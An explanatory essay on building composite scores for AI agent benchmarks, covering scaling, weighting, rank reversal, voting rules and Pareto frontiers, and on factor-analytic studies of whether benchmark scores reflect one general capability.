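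This problem is much older than AI agents. Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli (2011), in *Ratings and rankings*, illustrate it with a dean who gives equal weight to publications, teaching and administrative work. If publications have seven times the variance of each of the other two and the three are uncorrelated, publications account for 78% of the variance in the final scores and teaching for 11%. (The paper prints 1.6% for teaching, which is a slip because the three shares must add up to 100%.) Equal variances don't solve the problem if some of the three are correlated. When teaching and administration correlate at 0.7, each has a squared correlation of 0.66 with the final score, compared with 0.23 for publications, so a researcher could fairly complain that the equal weights favour teaching.

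Paruolo and colleagues found that a component's weight in a published index can differ from its influence, which they measure as the share of variance in the scores that would disappear if the component were held fixed. The Sustainable Society Index gives equal weight to "Sustainable Use of Resources" and "Sustainable World", but by this measure the first accounts for about two thirds of the variance in countries' scores and the second for less than a tenth. In the 2009 Human Development Index, the weights ranged from 11% to 33%, yet all four components had about the same influence because they were so strongly correlated that each ranked the countries in much the same way. Paruolo and colleagues prefer this measure to the effective weight because it can't be negative and also captures nonlinear relationships.

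An obvious fix for CLEAR is to rescale all five metrics to run from 0 to 1. Domain-Tuned stays first, but the order behind it becomes Plan-Execute, ReAct-GPT4, Reflexion, ReAct-GPT-o3 and ToolFormer. But the OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), written with the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, warns that min-max scaling can inflate a metric whose values lie close together. An efficacy score near 70% on 300 tasks has a standard error of about 2.6 points, so the 5.4-point range of efficacy scores is only about two standard errors wide. Stretching that range to run from 0 to 1 would make much of the ranking depend on chance.

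### How one new agent reorders the others

Suppose we add a seventh agent that costs $50 per task and takes 100 seconds. It can't score above 0.6 even if it is perfect on every other metric, so it comes last. But it also changes the worst values for cost and latency, which changes the other agents' scores.

| Agent | Index among six | Rank | Index with the seventh | Rank among the original six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
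| Domain-Tuned | 0.872 | 1 | 0.872 | 1 |
| ReAct-GPT-o3 | 0.801 | 2 | 0.811 | 5 |
| Plan-Execute | 0.741 | 3 | 0.839 | 2 |
| ToolFormer | 0.700 | 4 | 0.804 | 6 |
| ReAct-GPT4 | 0.629 | 5 | 0.819 | 3 |
| Reflexion | 0.453 | 6 | 0.815 | 4 |

Adding the seventh agent, priced at $50, drops ReAct-GPT-o3 from second to fifth, although the results of the original six agents haven't changed. The higher maximum price makes the difference between $0.31 and $5.12 count for much less in the combined score. A one-dollar difference in price now offsets 2 points of efficacy instead of 21, so the agents that complete more tasks move up. The ranking of the original six therefore changes even for a buyer who has no interest in the seventh.

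### Metrics as voters

One way to try to avoid the problem is to rank the agents on each metric and ignore how far apart their scores are. *Step 6* (Domínguez-Torreiro and Caperna, 2019), a set of training slides from the Joint Research Centre, lists nine ways to combine indicators, seven of which use ranks or pairwise comparisons. Most of these come from social choice theory, the study of how groups turn individual preferences into a collective decision. The tasks or metrics are the voters, and the agents or models are the candidates.

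*Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks* (Zhang and Hardt, 2024) gives an example with nine tasks and three models, then adds a fourth model, D.

| Number of tasks | Order of three models | Order after D enters |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | A, B, C | A, B, D, C |
| 3 | B, C, A | B, D, C, A |
| 2 | C, A, B | C, A, B, D |

A common rule is the win rate, which counts how often a model beats another on a task. At first, models A and B tie with 10 wins each, and C has 7. After model D is added, B has 19 wins, A has 16 and C has 9. (The paper prints 17 for A, an error that doesn't affect the order.) The results between A and B are the same on every task, but B now leads because it beats D on all nine tasks, while A beats D on only six.

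The other natural rule is a majority vote across tasks between each pair of models. The results among A, B and C then don't depend on D, but they give no ranking here, because A beats B on six of the nine tasks, B beats C on seven, and C beats A on five.

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that this difficulty is general. With three or more candidates, no rule based only on rankings can satisfy all of the following conditions:

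- It produces a consistent ranking whatever the voters' rankings are.
- If every voter prefers A to B, so does the result.
- The order of A and B depends only on how the voters rank those two.
- No single voter always decides the outcome.

Arrow's theorem doesn't apply to CLEAR, because CLEAR uses the scores themselves. An average of scores can meet the third condition if each agent's score depends only on its own results. CLEAR fails this condition because min-max scaling makes each agent's score depend on the worst agent in the group.

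These problems also arise with real data. *Beyond Arrow* (Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) used published results for language models on 57 exam subjects and treated metrics such as accuracy, response time and output length as voters. In 51 subjects, it found sets of three metrics whose majority votes ranked the models in a circle. When the metrics were combined by average rank instead, adding one model reversed the order of two others in 44 subjects. In world history, adding a Llama 2 model, the least accurate of all, moved Claude 3 Opus from third place to fifth.

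Because the researchers were looking for reversals, these counts show only that one is usually possible. They also found many cases without cycles. A majority vote among the metrics gives a consistent ranking if the models can be lined up so that each metric's scores peak at one position and fall steadily on either side. Such a line might run from small, fast models to large, accurate ones. For 1,426 of 3,486 combinations of models and metrics, this condition held in all 57 subjects.

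If each of the five metrics gets one vote, CLEAR's six agents happen to form a ranking without cycles. Domain-Tuned beats every other agent, followed by Plan-Execute, Reflexion, ReAct-GPT4, ReAct-GPT-o3 and ToolFormer. But voting doesn't account for the size of a difference. Reflexion beats ReAct-GPT4 by three votes to two, though it costs 78% more and leads by at most 3 points on the three metrics it wins.

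The more the parts of a benchmark differ in how they rank models, the more fragile the combined ranking tends to be. Zhang and Hardt measured this disagreement across tasks, then searched for harmless changes that would disturb the overall ranking as much as possible. For benchmarks that average scores, they added random labels to some tasks, and the correlation between disagreement and sensitivity was 0.96. For benchmarks that use win rates, they added weaker models, and the correlation was 0.61. These were the worst changes the search could find, so ordinary changes will usually have less effect. The finding is still a problem for a suite like CLEAR, whose purpose is to include metrics that disagree.

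A rule that is unstable in one way may be robust in another. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues, 2026) examines how many tasks' test data a developer would have to train a model on to put it at the top of a leaderboard. On BIG-Bench Hard, a set of 24 reasoning tasks with results for 4,507 models, the median model needed 13 tasks if the leaderboard averaged scores and 22 if it used win rates. With an average, a huge gain on one task can make up for mediocre results elsewhere, while a win rate limits what any one task can contribute. Win rates were the hardest to rig in this way, even though adding a new model can change how they rank the existing ones.

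### When a strength can offset a failure

The usual way to combine metrics is the arithmetic mean, in which a gain on one metric can always make up for a loss on another. Mehta calls policy violations "hard failures" and says that a single unauthorised data disclosure can invalidate an otherwise perfect performance, but under the formula, gains on other metrics can offset violations. If one of the middle agents broke policy in an extra 10% of the relevant actions, its index would fall by 0.02, and a saving of 49 cents per task would make up for that. Domain-Tuned could break policy in 42% of the relevant actions instead of 7% and still rank first.

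An agent that does nothing would also score well. It costs nothing, takes no time and breaks no rules, so it would get 0.2 × (1 + 1 + 0 + 1 + 0) = 0.600, if an agent without violations gets full marks for assurance. Adding it would change the scale for the other agents, and ReAct-GPT4, which completes 72% of its tasks, would then score 0.595.

A geometric mean makes it harder for a high score to offset a low one than an arithmetic mean does. With equal weights, it is the nth root of the product of n scores. Suppose one agent scores 0.95 for efficacy and 0.40 for assurance, and another scores 0.65 for both. The first agent has the higher arithmetic mean (0.675 against 0.65), but the second has the higher geometric mean (0.65 against about 0.62).

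| | First agent | Second agent |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | (0.95 + 0.40) / 2 = 0.675 | 0.650 |
| Geometric mean | √(0.95 × 0.40) = 0.616 | 0.650 |

The Human Development Index switched to a geometric mean in 2010 to make it harder for a country to offset poor health or education with a high income. The OECD handbook adds that a geometric mean gives a country more reason to work on its weakest area, because improvement there raises the overall score most.

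For agents, a geometric mean keeps the do-nothing agent from scoring well, because its efficacy of zero makes the whole product zero. But it can't be combined with CLEAR's scaling, since Reflexion would also get zero merely for being the most expensive of the six agents. It also still penalizes safety failures too lightly. If Domain-Tuned broke policy in 42% of the relevant actions, it would still beat ReAct-GPT-o3 by 0.784 to 0.780.

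Whether a gain on one metric can offset a loss on another depends on who bears the loss and whether anyone can repair it. The insurer can reasonably accept an agent that takes two seconds longer if it costs less, because the insurer gets the saving and the delay does little harm. It can even put a price on a badly worded letter. But a patient whose medical file goes to a stranger gets nothing from the insurer's lower costs, and nobody can undo the disclosure. The policy adherence score doesn't distinguish the badly worded letter from the leaked file, because it counts each as one violation.

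According to the handbook, neither mean is suitable if the designer decides that a gain in one area must not make up for a loss in another. A simple alternative is a minimum threshold, as in EnterpriseVal. CLEAR includes such a threshold, but not in its formula. Mehta says critical applications require a pass^8 of at least 80%. The best of the six agents reaches 72.8%, so none of them should be deployed for such work, even though one still ranks first on the index.

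A threshold can separate agents that perform almost equally well. If it is set at 80%, an agent scoring 79% fails and one scoring 81% passes, though another set of tasks could easily reverse the results. Checking a threshold for rare, serious violations also takes a very large test. If an agent commits no serious violations in 300 relevant actions, its true rate could still be as high as 1% (the upper end of a 95% confidence range). Showing that the rate is below one in a thousand takes about 3,000 actions without a violation.

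### Fixed reference points and ranges of ranks

The simplest way to guard against rank reversal is to fix the ends of the scale in advance. The insurer might decide that a free task scores 1 for cost and a task that costs $10, the price of having staff do it, scores 0. For latency, it might score an instant answer 1 and a 30-second wait 0. An agent that costs $50 per task then gets 0 for cost and doesn't change the other agents' scores. Scores also stay comparable from year to year, which they wouldn't if the scale depended on the agents tested that year.

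Someone still has to choose the reference points, and the choice can change the ranking. With reference points of $10 and 30 seconds, Plan-Execute beats ReAct-GPT-o3 by 0.779 to 0.777. With $6 and 15 seconds, ReAct-GPT-o3 wins by 0.745 to 0.717. But this change comes from a decision that people can see and dispute, such as how much a second of waiting matters, rather than from which agents happened to be compared.

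Several formulas are usually defensible, so the OECD handbook recommends recalculating an index under different scales, weights and rules, and publishing each entry's range of ranks. The table below does this for CLEAR's six agents. The second row uses the weights Mehta suggests for financial services, 0.4 for reliability and 0.3 for assurance, and splits the remaining 0.3 equally among the other three metrics.

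| Version | Domain-Tuned | Plan-Execute | ReAct-GPT-o3 | ReAct-GPT4 | Reflexion | ToolFormer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLEAR, equal weights | 1 | 3 | 2 | 5 | 6 | 4 |
| CLEAR, weights for finance | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 6 | 4 |
| All five metrics rescaled | 1 | 2 | 5 | 3 | 4 | 6 |
| Fixed points, $10 and 30 s | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 6 | 4 |
| Majority of the five metrics | 1 | 2 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 6 |
| Range | 1 | 2–3 | 2–5 | 3–5 | 3–6 | 4–6 |

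Domain-Tuned ranks first under every formula. With CLEAR's own scaling, and the other four metrics weighted equally, efficacy would need more than 91% of the weight for another agent to overtake Domain-Tuned. Plan-Execute ranks second fairly consistently. The ranks of the other four agents depend mainly on the formula. The ranges reflect only the choice of formula, and would be wider if they included errors from tasks, graders and repeated runs.

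### The Pareto frontier

An evaluator can also avoid weights by discarding only dominated agents. One agent dominates another if it is at least as good on every metric and better on at least one. The remaining agents form the Pareto frontier. A dominated agent can't be a buyer's best choice under any positive weights, as long as the metrics cover everything the buyer cares about.

Mehta marks three agents as Pareto-optimal: ReAct-GPT-o3, Plan-Execute and Domain-Tuned. By the paper's own table, the first of these is a mistake.

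| | ReAct-GPT-o3 | Domain-Tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | $0.31 | $0.27 |
| Latency | 4.2 s | 3.8 s |
| Efficacy | 68.7% | 70.3% |
| Policy adherence | 0.85 | 0.93 |
| pass^8 | 52.1% | 72.8% |

ReAct-GPT-o3 is worse than Domain-Tuned in every row, yet the paper calls it the optimal choice for cost. The paper also says that Plan-Execute dominates Reflexion, but Reflexion completes more tasks (74.1% against 71.9%) and follows policy more often (0.91 against 0.88). Domain-Tuned also dominates ToolFormer, and the four agents that no other agent dominates make up the frontier.

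Even this frontier is uncertain. Domain-Tuned has the best result on every metric except efficacy, so the other three are on the frontier only because they complete slightly more tasks. They lead it by 1.6, 2.0 and 3.8 points, and the difference between two efficacy scores has a standard error of up to about 3.7 points (less if the agents tend to fail on the same tasks).

The published efficacy figures also conflict. Mehta's appendix breaks down the results for three agents by type of work. Averaging these results, weighted by the number of tasks of each type, gives Domain-Tuned an efficacy of 73.4% instead of 70.3%, Plan-Execute 70.7% instead of 71.9%, and ReAct-GPT4 70.5% instead of 72.3%. If the breakdown is right, Domain-Tuned dominates every agent but Reflexion.

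A frontier becomes less useful as a suite grows, because each extra metric gives an agent another chance to be best at something and so be on the frontier. The do-nothing agent would be on it too, because no agent costs less. The insurer still can't choose which agent on the frontier to buy until somebody decides how much an extra completed task is worth.

### What a single number does well

Choosing an agent implies some trade-off between the metrics, even if the buyer refuses to combine them. Writing the trade-off down as a formula lets colleagues challenge it before the purchase and apply it consistently to every vendor. If the insurer's managers had seen that a dollar counts as much as 21 points of efficacy in CLEAR, they could have said whether they agreed.

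A single number is also useful for a first selection. If forty vendors reply to a tender, the insurer can remove those that miss a minimum or that another vendor dominates, use an index to pick five of the rest, and study those five in detail. A few ranking errors in the middle of the list do little harm at that stage. An index with fixed reference points can also show whether an agent improves overall from one version to the next.

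Another benefit, according to the OECD handbook, is that the public finds one figure easier to interpret than many separate indicators. The handbook describes such figures as a way to start a discussion, and uses the United Nations' Technology Achievement Index to show why the discussion has to go further. Finland and Japan have similar overall scores, 74 and 70, but Finland scored 19 for patents to Japan's 100, and 100 for university enrolment in science and engineering to Japan's 36.

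## Whether agent benchmarks measure one capability or several

An index such as CLEAR combines unlike quantities, so its weights need justification. An index of benchmark scores would need much less justification if a single ability drove all the scores, because most sensible weights would then rank the agents in nearly the same order.

Researchers have looked for such an ability mainly in language model leaderboards, which include some agent tasks and have far more data than agent leaderboards. Their main tool is factor analysis, which goes back to the psychologist Charles Spearman. In 1904 he noticed that people's scores on very different mental tests all correlate positively, and he proposed a general intelligence to explain the correlations.

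### From a table of correlations to a factor

Suppose many agents take four benchmarks and their scores correlate as follows (the numbers are invented).

| | Coding | Web | Retail service | Airline service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 1 | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.54 |
| Web | 0.72 | 1 | 0.56 | 0.48 |
| Retail service | 0.63 | 0.56 | 1 | 0.42 |
| Airline service | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.42 | 1 |

If one ability lies behind all four, each correlation is the product of two loadings (the strengths of its effects on the two benchmarks). The loading of coding then follows from its correlations with any two other benchmarks. Web and retail give

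(0.72 × 0.63) / 0.56 = 0.81

which is the square of the loading, so the loading is 0.9. Web and airline give (0.72 × 0.54) / 0.48, which is 0.81 again. Every other route gives the same answer, so one factor is enough to explain the table. The remaining loadings are 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6.

Suppose retail and airline correlate at 0.62 instead of 0.42. The squared loading of coding calculated from those two benchmarks is then (0.63 × 0.54) / 0.62, or 0.55, which contradicts the 0.81. No single set of loadings fits any more, and the analyst needs a second factor that the two service benchmarks share. The analyst can't tell from the correlations whether that factor is skill with customers or only reflects the same language model playing the customer in both.

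Real tables never fit exactly, so analysts need a rule for how many factors to keep. Each dimension of the table has an eigenvalue, which measures how much variance it accounts for, in units of one benchmark's variance. With twelve benchmarks, the eigenvalues add up to 12, so a dimension with an eigenvalue of 6 accounts for half the variance. Random numbers produce some eigenvalues above 1 by chance, so a common rule, parallel analysis, keeps a factor only if its eigenvalue exceeds the corresponding eigenvalue in 95% of random tables of the same size.

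Published percentages of explained variance are shares of either total variance or common variance. Principal component analysis divides up all the variance, including whatever is specific to one benchmark, while factor analysis, a closely related method, divides up only the variance that benchmarks share. A first component with 75% of the total variance is therefore a different result from a first factor with 75% of the common variance.

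### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The best-known index built on a single ability comes from the research organisation Epoch AI. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, explain the method. A model's expected score on a benchmark is

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how steeply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%.

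Ho and colleagues estimate a capability of 2.65 for GPT-5 and 1.77 for GPT-4o. On a hypothetical benchmark with a difficulty of 2 and a slope of 3, the formula predicts scores of 88% for GPT-5 and 33% for GPT-4o. If the difficulty were 0 instead, both would score above 99%, and the benchmark could no longer separate them. The units are arbitrary, because Ho and colleagues set the scale by giving one old benchmark, WinoGrande, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1.

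The method can compare models that were never tested on the same benchmark, because models tested on several benchmarks link the rest together. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models and 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations. The index now draws on 41 benchmarks, and Epoch AI also publishes separate versions for software engineering and mathematics.

The formula assumes a single ability and doesn't test whether there is one. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that one number can't fully capture what a model can do, and say they chose it for simplicity. The prediction errors show how well the assumption works. For benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the predictions explained 81% of the variance on average. The capability estimates also explained 85% of the variance in the logarithm of models' time horizons, compared with a median of 62% for single benchmarks. A model's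 time horizon is how long a task can take a person before the model stops completing it reliably.

The remaining errors aren't random, though. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified. On GeoBench, which involves images, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse.

Two further analyses show the same mixture. Epoch AI calculated rank correlations between pairs of benchmarks and found a median of 0.73. The median was 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 for pairs in different categories. (A later passage on the same page swaps the last two figures, apparently by mistake.) So a model that ranks high in coding usually ranks high in mathematics too. But some pairs have as few as five models in common, so individual correlations can be far off.

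Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* applies principal component analysis to the data behind the index. The first component explains about half the variance, and every listed benchmark has a positive weight on it. The second component is only borderline significant by parallel analysis. Its largest positive weights are on four agent benchmarks (The Agent Company, OSUniverse, OSWorld and the Factorio Learning Environment), and its negative weights are on tests of vision and hard mathematics. It is called "Claudiness" because the five highest-scoring models on it are all Claude models. The five lowest are all from OpenAI.

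This second component is small, but it matters to anyone who evaluates agents because it separates agent tasks from other tasks. Two models with the same overall capability could still differ on the work a buyer needs. The component is weak evidence by itself, though, because many scores were missing and Epoch AI filled the gaps with values from the most similar models, which may have strengthened existing patterns.

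### Zhu's study of economic benchmarks

In *One Capability or Many?*, Zhu (2026) asks whether benchmarks of paid work measure anything beyond general test-taking ability. Zhu uses a snapshot of the Artificial Analysis leaderboard from 6 July 2026. A single operator runs every model on that leaderboard in the same way, so test conditions differ little.

The snapshot had 548 model configurations, each a model with a particular reasoning setting. Zhu kept 421 of them and twelve benchmarks. Four of the benchmarks are economic:

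- GDPval, in which judges compare two models' work on professional tasks
- Terminal-Bench v2.1, which sets tasks on a computer's command line
- τ³-Banking, which requires an agent to follow a bank's policies over several steps
- τ²-Bench, a successor to the customer-service benchmark τ-bench

The other eight cover academic knowledge, scientific coding, long documents and instruction following. Only 96 configurations had scores on all twelve benchmarks, and the main results are based on those 96.

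Zhu wrote down four hypotheses, one of which has two parts, and set numerical thresholds for them before looking at the data. According to the file records, the plan predates the snapshot by 59 minutes, but Zhu deposited it publicly only afterwards.

| Hypothesis | Threshold | Result | Met? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One factor dominates | over 50% of common variance | 74.5% | yes |
| That factor tracks release date | R² of at least 0.30 | 0.505 | yes |
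| Removing the date trend shrinks it | by at least 15 points | 14.9 points | no |
| Economic benchmarks form their own factor | parallel analysis keeps such a factor | only one factor kept | no |
| Several factors predict economic scores better than one index | interval excludes zero, most benchmarks improve | error lower by 0.037 (0.019 to 0.055) | yes, with linear learners |

#### The structural test

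The scores are close to one-dimensional. Every pair of benchmarks correlates positively, with a mean rank correlation of 0.79. The first eigenvalue is 9.53 out of 12, above the random threshold of 1.79. The second is 0.91, below its threshold of 1.57, so parallel analysis keeps one factor.

The general dimension is probably stronger than the published 74.5% suggests, because the split between factors depends on how the method orients them. Zhu extracted three factors, since a single factor would hold 100% of the common variance by definition. The three contribute 7.79, 2.34 and 0.32, for a total of 10.45, so the first holds 74.5%. The variance peculiar to single benchmarks averages (12 − 10.45) / 12, or about 0.13 per benchmark. A factor in the direction of the largest eigenvalue, 9.53, would therefore hold roughly 9.53 − 0.13 = 9.4 of the 10.45 units, or 90%.

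To remove the date trend, Zhu fitted a straight line to each benchmark's scores by release date and repeated the analysis on what was left. The first factor's share fell from 74.5% to 59.6%. This drop missed the threshold by a tenth of a point, but the miss means very little because the drop's 95% interval runs from −5.3 to 32.7 points. With one row per base model, the drop was 24.1 points and would have met the threshold, but Zhu kept the original verdict.

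Parallel analysis still kept only one factor after this adjustment, so the economic benchmarks didn't get a factor of their own. When Zhu extracted three factors anyway, all four economic benchmarks loaded most heavily on the first, from 0.50 for τ²-Bench to 1.01 for Terminal-Bench v2.1. But some non-economic benchmarks also load heavily on it. Terminal-Bench Hard, which Zhu classed as scientific coding, loads at 0.82, and AA-Omniscience, a knowledge test that penalises made-up answers, loads at 0.69, higher than two of the economic benchmarks. If the factor is real, "agent tasks" would describe it better than "paid work", though neither label would explain the knowledge test's loading.

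#### The predictive test

In the other test, Zhu hid one economic benchmark at a time and predicted its scores from the remaining eleven, using either a simple index (the mean of the eleven scores) or three factors calculated from them. Zhu trained both predictors on four fifths of the models and tested them on the other fifth, recalculating the factors each time so that no information leaked from the test models.

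| Information used | Variance explained in hidden economic scores |
|---|---|
| Release timing and scale | 45.9% |
| Mean of the other benchmarks | 77.1% |
| First factor alone | 11.0% |
| Three factors | 80.8% |

The first factor does so badly by itself that it can't be the broad ability captured by the simple mean. Using all three factors instead of the mean lowered the average squared error from about 0.225 to 0.188, with scores scaled to a variance of 1. This drop of 0.037 is about a sixth of the error left by the mean. The gain was clear for GDPval, Terminal-Bench v2.1 and τ³-Banking, but the interval for the gain on τ²-Bench included zero.

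These results come from ridge regression, which adds up weighted inputs while keeping the weights small. Elastic net, a similar linear method, gave a gain of 0.036. Two methods based on decision trees gave the opposite result, with error rising by 0.23 for random forests and by 0.18 for gradient boosting when three factors replaced the mean.

The reversal is much larger than the gain, but it probably has more to do with the tree methods than with the benchmarks. Trees split the data at thresholds and need many cases to trace a smooth relationship, and Zhu had only 96. They also did worse than ridge regression when they used the mean alone. Still, the plan hadn't specified a learning method, so the hypothesis passed partly because of a choice Zhu made later.

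The three factors also improved predictions for the eight benchmarks that don't cover paid work, by 0.048 on average. The whole set of benchmarks, including the economic ones, has some structure that a single mean does not capture.

#### Why the two tests can disagree

Parallel analysis tests whether a second dimension is large. Even a very small dimension can be useful, and the predictive test checks for that.

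Suppose every pair of twelve benchmarks correlates at 0.79, except one pair that correlates at 0.94. The second eigenvalue of the correlation matrix is only 0.33, so parallel analysis would keep one factor. But for either benchmark in that pair, the mean of the other eleven explains 80% of the variance, while its partner alone explains 88%. Using only the mean therefore loses useful information, even though the usual rule finds no second factor.

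Zhu attributes part of the disagreement to the small sample, which raises the random threshold. Adding models would lower the threshold, but even with an unlimited number it would only fall to 1, and a second eigenvalue of 0.91 would still be below it.

The invented pair also suggests a less interesting explanation for the gain, which is that some of Zhu's benchmarks are closely related. Terminal-Bench v2.1 and Terminal-Bench Hard come from one family, and τ²-Bench and τ³-Banking come from another. A mean gives a related benchmark the same weight as a physics test, while three factors can give it more. Zhu acknowledges that hiding all four economic benchmarks at once would have been a stricter test, but didn't run it. That test would still have left Terminal-Bench Hard among the predictors.

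This weakens the protocol that Zhu recommends for new benchmarks. Under that protocol, a benchmark that passes both tests adds a construct, one that passes only the predictive test shares structure with the others beyond the general index, and one that fails both measures general progress again. But a near copy of an existing benchmark could pass the predictive test because it is redundant. Existing benchmarks also would not predict scores on a benchmark of something truly new, which is why Zhu accepts that such a benchmark needs outside evidence.

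### Other estimates of the number of dimensions

*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) also analyzed Artificial Analysis data, covering 156 models and ten benchmarks. It too found one factor, which explained 75% of the total variance. This result is only partly independent of Zhu's because the data come from the same leaderboard.

Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, argues that the general factor was once stronger than it is now. The study collected published scores on 14 benchmarks for 39 models from 2019 to 2025, but more than half of the possible scores are missing. Its main analysis uses the 19 models with scores on five benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics, coding and science. The first component explains 90% of the variance, or 77% after removing the date trend, and no second component passes parallel analysis.

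The "fall" was measured on much smaller groups of models. The first component explained 92% of the variance among seven models released between March 2023 and March 2024, and 77% among seven released in the following six months. For the period after that, Krakauer had only four models and four benchmarks, and the share was 64%. Seven models are too few to establish a change from 92% to 77%, and Krakauer calls the 64% figure descriptive. The drop could also come from the benchmarks. When most new models score near the top of an old benchmark, the remaining differences are small and partly random, so that benchmark's correlations with others shrink.

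Krakauer also reports that, once the first component is removed, the ten correlations between benchmarks have a mean of −0.24 and seven are negative, and interprets this as specialisation hidden under the general factor. The negative mean is largely a result of arithmetic. The five benchmarks have almost equal weights in the first component, so each model's remaining scores must add up to nearly zero. Five quantities that always add up to zero and vary about equally have a mean correlation of about −0.25, whether or not any skills trade off. The correlations between individual pairs are more informative. The two hardest tests, of mathematics and science, still correlate at 0.59 after the first component is removed.

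In the largest study, *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) found support for more dimensions. They analysed how more than 4,000 open models answered individual questions on six benchmarks of the Open LLM Leaderboard. They compared six possible structures, including one general factor, six unrelated factors and six correlated ones, and preferred a bifactor model, in which every question depends on a general factor and on a second factor specific to its benchmark. The bifactor model separated right from wrong answers in held-out data with an AUC of 0.95 (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect), compared with 0.90 for the general factor alone. Six unrelated factors also reached 0.95, but they fitted the correlations in the data less well.

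The specific factors behave differently from the general one. Larger models score higher on the general factor, and this relationship is very stable. The factor for IFEval, a test of following instructions, has almost no relationship with size and depends mainly on how developers tuned the model. When the models were ranked by the general factor instead of the published average, about 90% of those in the top 10% stayed there, but only one model in the top 1% did.

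Hardy and colleagues warn that bifactor models are known to exaggerate the general factor in human data. Many of the 4,000 AI models are also modified copies of a few originals, so the sample provides much less independent evidence than 4,000 unrelated models would. The more flexible structures fitted well even when the researchers assigned questions to benchmarks at random, so benchmark names only partly describe the remaining structure.

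| Study | Data | Share of the first dimension | Dimensions supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | benchmarks since 2023, models with at least 8 scores | about half of total variance | one, perhaps two |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 models, 10 benchmarks | 75% of total variance | one |
| Krakauer | 19 models, 5 benchmarks | 90% of total variance, 77% without the date trend | one |
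| Zhu | 96 configurations, 12 benchmarks | 79.4% of total variance, 74.5% of common variance | one by parallel analysis, more for prediction |
| Hardy and colleagues | over 4,000 models, 6 benchmarks | not reported as a share | one general and six specific |

All five studies find a strong first dimension, but they disagree about whether the remaining variation is structure or noise. The answer depends partly on whether the researchers counted large dimensions or looked for useful ones.

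### Models released years apart

Two unrelated skills will correlate across a leaderboard if both improve over time. In Krakauer's data, release date accounts for 47% of the variance in scores on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, and 72% on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate science. That shared trend alone would produce a correlation of √(0.47 × 0.72), or 0.58, between the two tests. With the trend removed, the scores still correlate at 0.47.

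Epoch AI gives the same warning about its own correlations. Its time-horizon data cover models from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025, and models that far apart will rank the same way on almost any test. A benchmark that covers only recent models may well rank them in a different order than other benchmarks do.

The trend can't be the whole explanation, since one dominant factor remains after its removal in both Krakauer's and Zhu's data. That factor may not be a single ability, because developers release small and large models at the same time, and the larger ones tend to be better at everything. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* found that the dominant factor on the Open LLM Leaderboard seems to be a proxy for model size. According to Zhu, removing the effect of size in that study lowered the mean correlation between tests from 0.64 to 0.48.

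Newer models are more capable, so subtracting the release-date trend also subtracts some of that improvement. Whether to subtract it depends on the question. Someone measuring how much AI has improved since 2023 should keep the trend, while an insurer choosing among models released this month should remove it, because it can't help tell them apart.

Epoch AI describes two worlds that could produce much the same correlations between benchmark scores. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that seem unrelated, so improving it raises performance on all of them. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but developers work on all of them at once because customers want them all. Epoch AI takes Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic concentrated on coding agents and its models didn't become exceptional at advanced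 mathematics.

In the deep world, upgrading to a model with a higher index should improve the insurer's claims review even if nobody trained the model on claims, whereas in the contingent world it will do so only if some developer worked on similar tasks.

### Agents with different scaffolds

Most of these studies hold the scaffold constant or use tests that don't need one. Artificial Analysis deliberately runs all its models in one setup, which is sensible for comparing models. But agent leaderboards rank combinations of models and scaffolds, and a factor that is dominant when only the model varies might be less dominant there.

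*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) tested five models in three scaffolds on GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants. The scaffolds were a simple loop of reasoning and acting, one that planned first and then executed, and one that divided the work among a planner, an actor and a rater. Changing the scaffold shifted one model's accuracy by up to 28 percentage points. On the harder questions, the three-part scaffold beat the simple loop for Claude models but not for the models from Google and OpenAI. The strongest Claude model gained the most from structured scaffolds on those questions, although the researchers had predicted that stronger models would depend less on the scaffold.

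A single scale can accommodate scaffolds if each one helps every model equally. Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Psychometrics*, build such a scale for four coding benchmarks. The chance that an agent solves a task depends on

ability of the model + ability of the scaffold − difficulty of the task

through the same S-shaped curve that Epoch AI uses. This lets them predict results for combinations that nobody has tested. But the formula adds the same amount to every model in a given scaffold, so changing the scaffold can never change the order of the models. On Online Mind2Web, it did. The formula also had little chance to fail on two of the four coding benchmarks, because they run every model in the same scaffold.

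In their analysis of the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, Hardy and colleagues estimate an 84% probability that the set of tasks an agent solves varies more with its scaffold than with its model. They also found some support for a common dimension. After adjusting for scaffolds and benchmarks, their estimates of models' general performance agreed better with four outside agent benchmarks than simple averages did (a mean Kendall's correlation of 0.79 against 0.46). Three of those comparisons involved only six or seven models, and Hardy and colleagues say the result doesn't prove that agents have a single capability. The result also applies to models averaged over scaffolds, whereas the insurer buys one model in one scaffold.

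### What a common factor stands for

A factor summarises whatever the chosen benchmarks have in common. Eight of Zhu's twelve benchmarks test knowledge, scientific coding and similar skills, so the general factor is weighted towards those. If an operator added five more coding benchmarks, the factor would shift towards coding even if the models stayed the same. Shared scoring formats, which Desai and colleagues studied, can also contribute to the factor.

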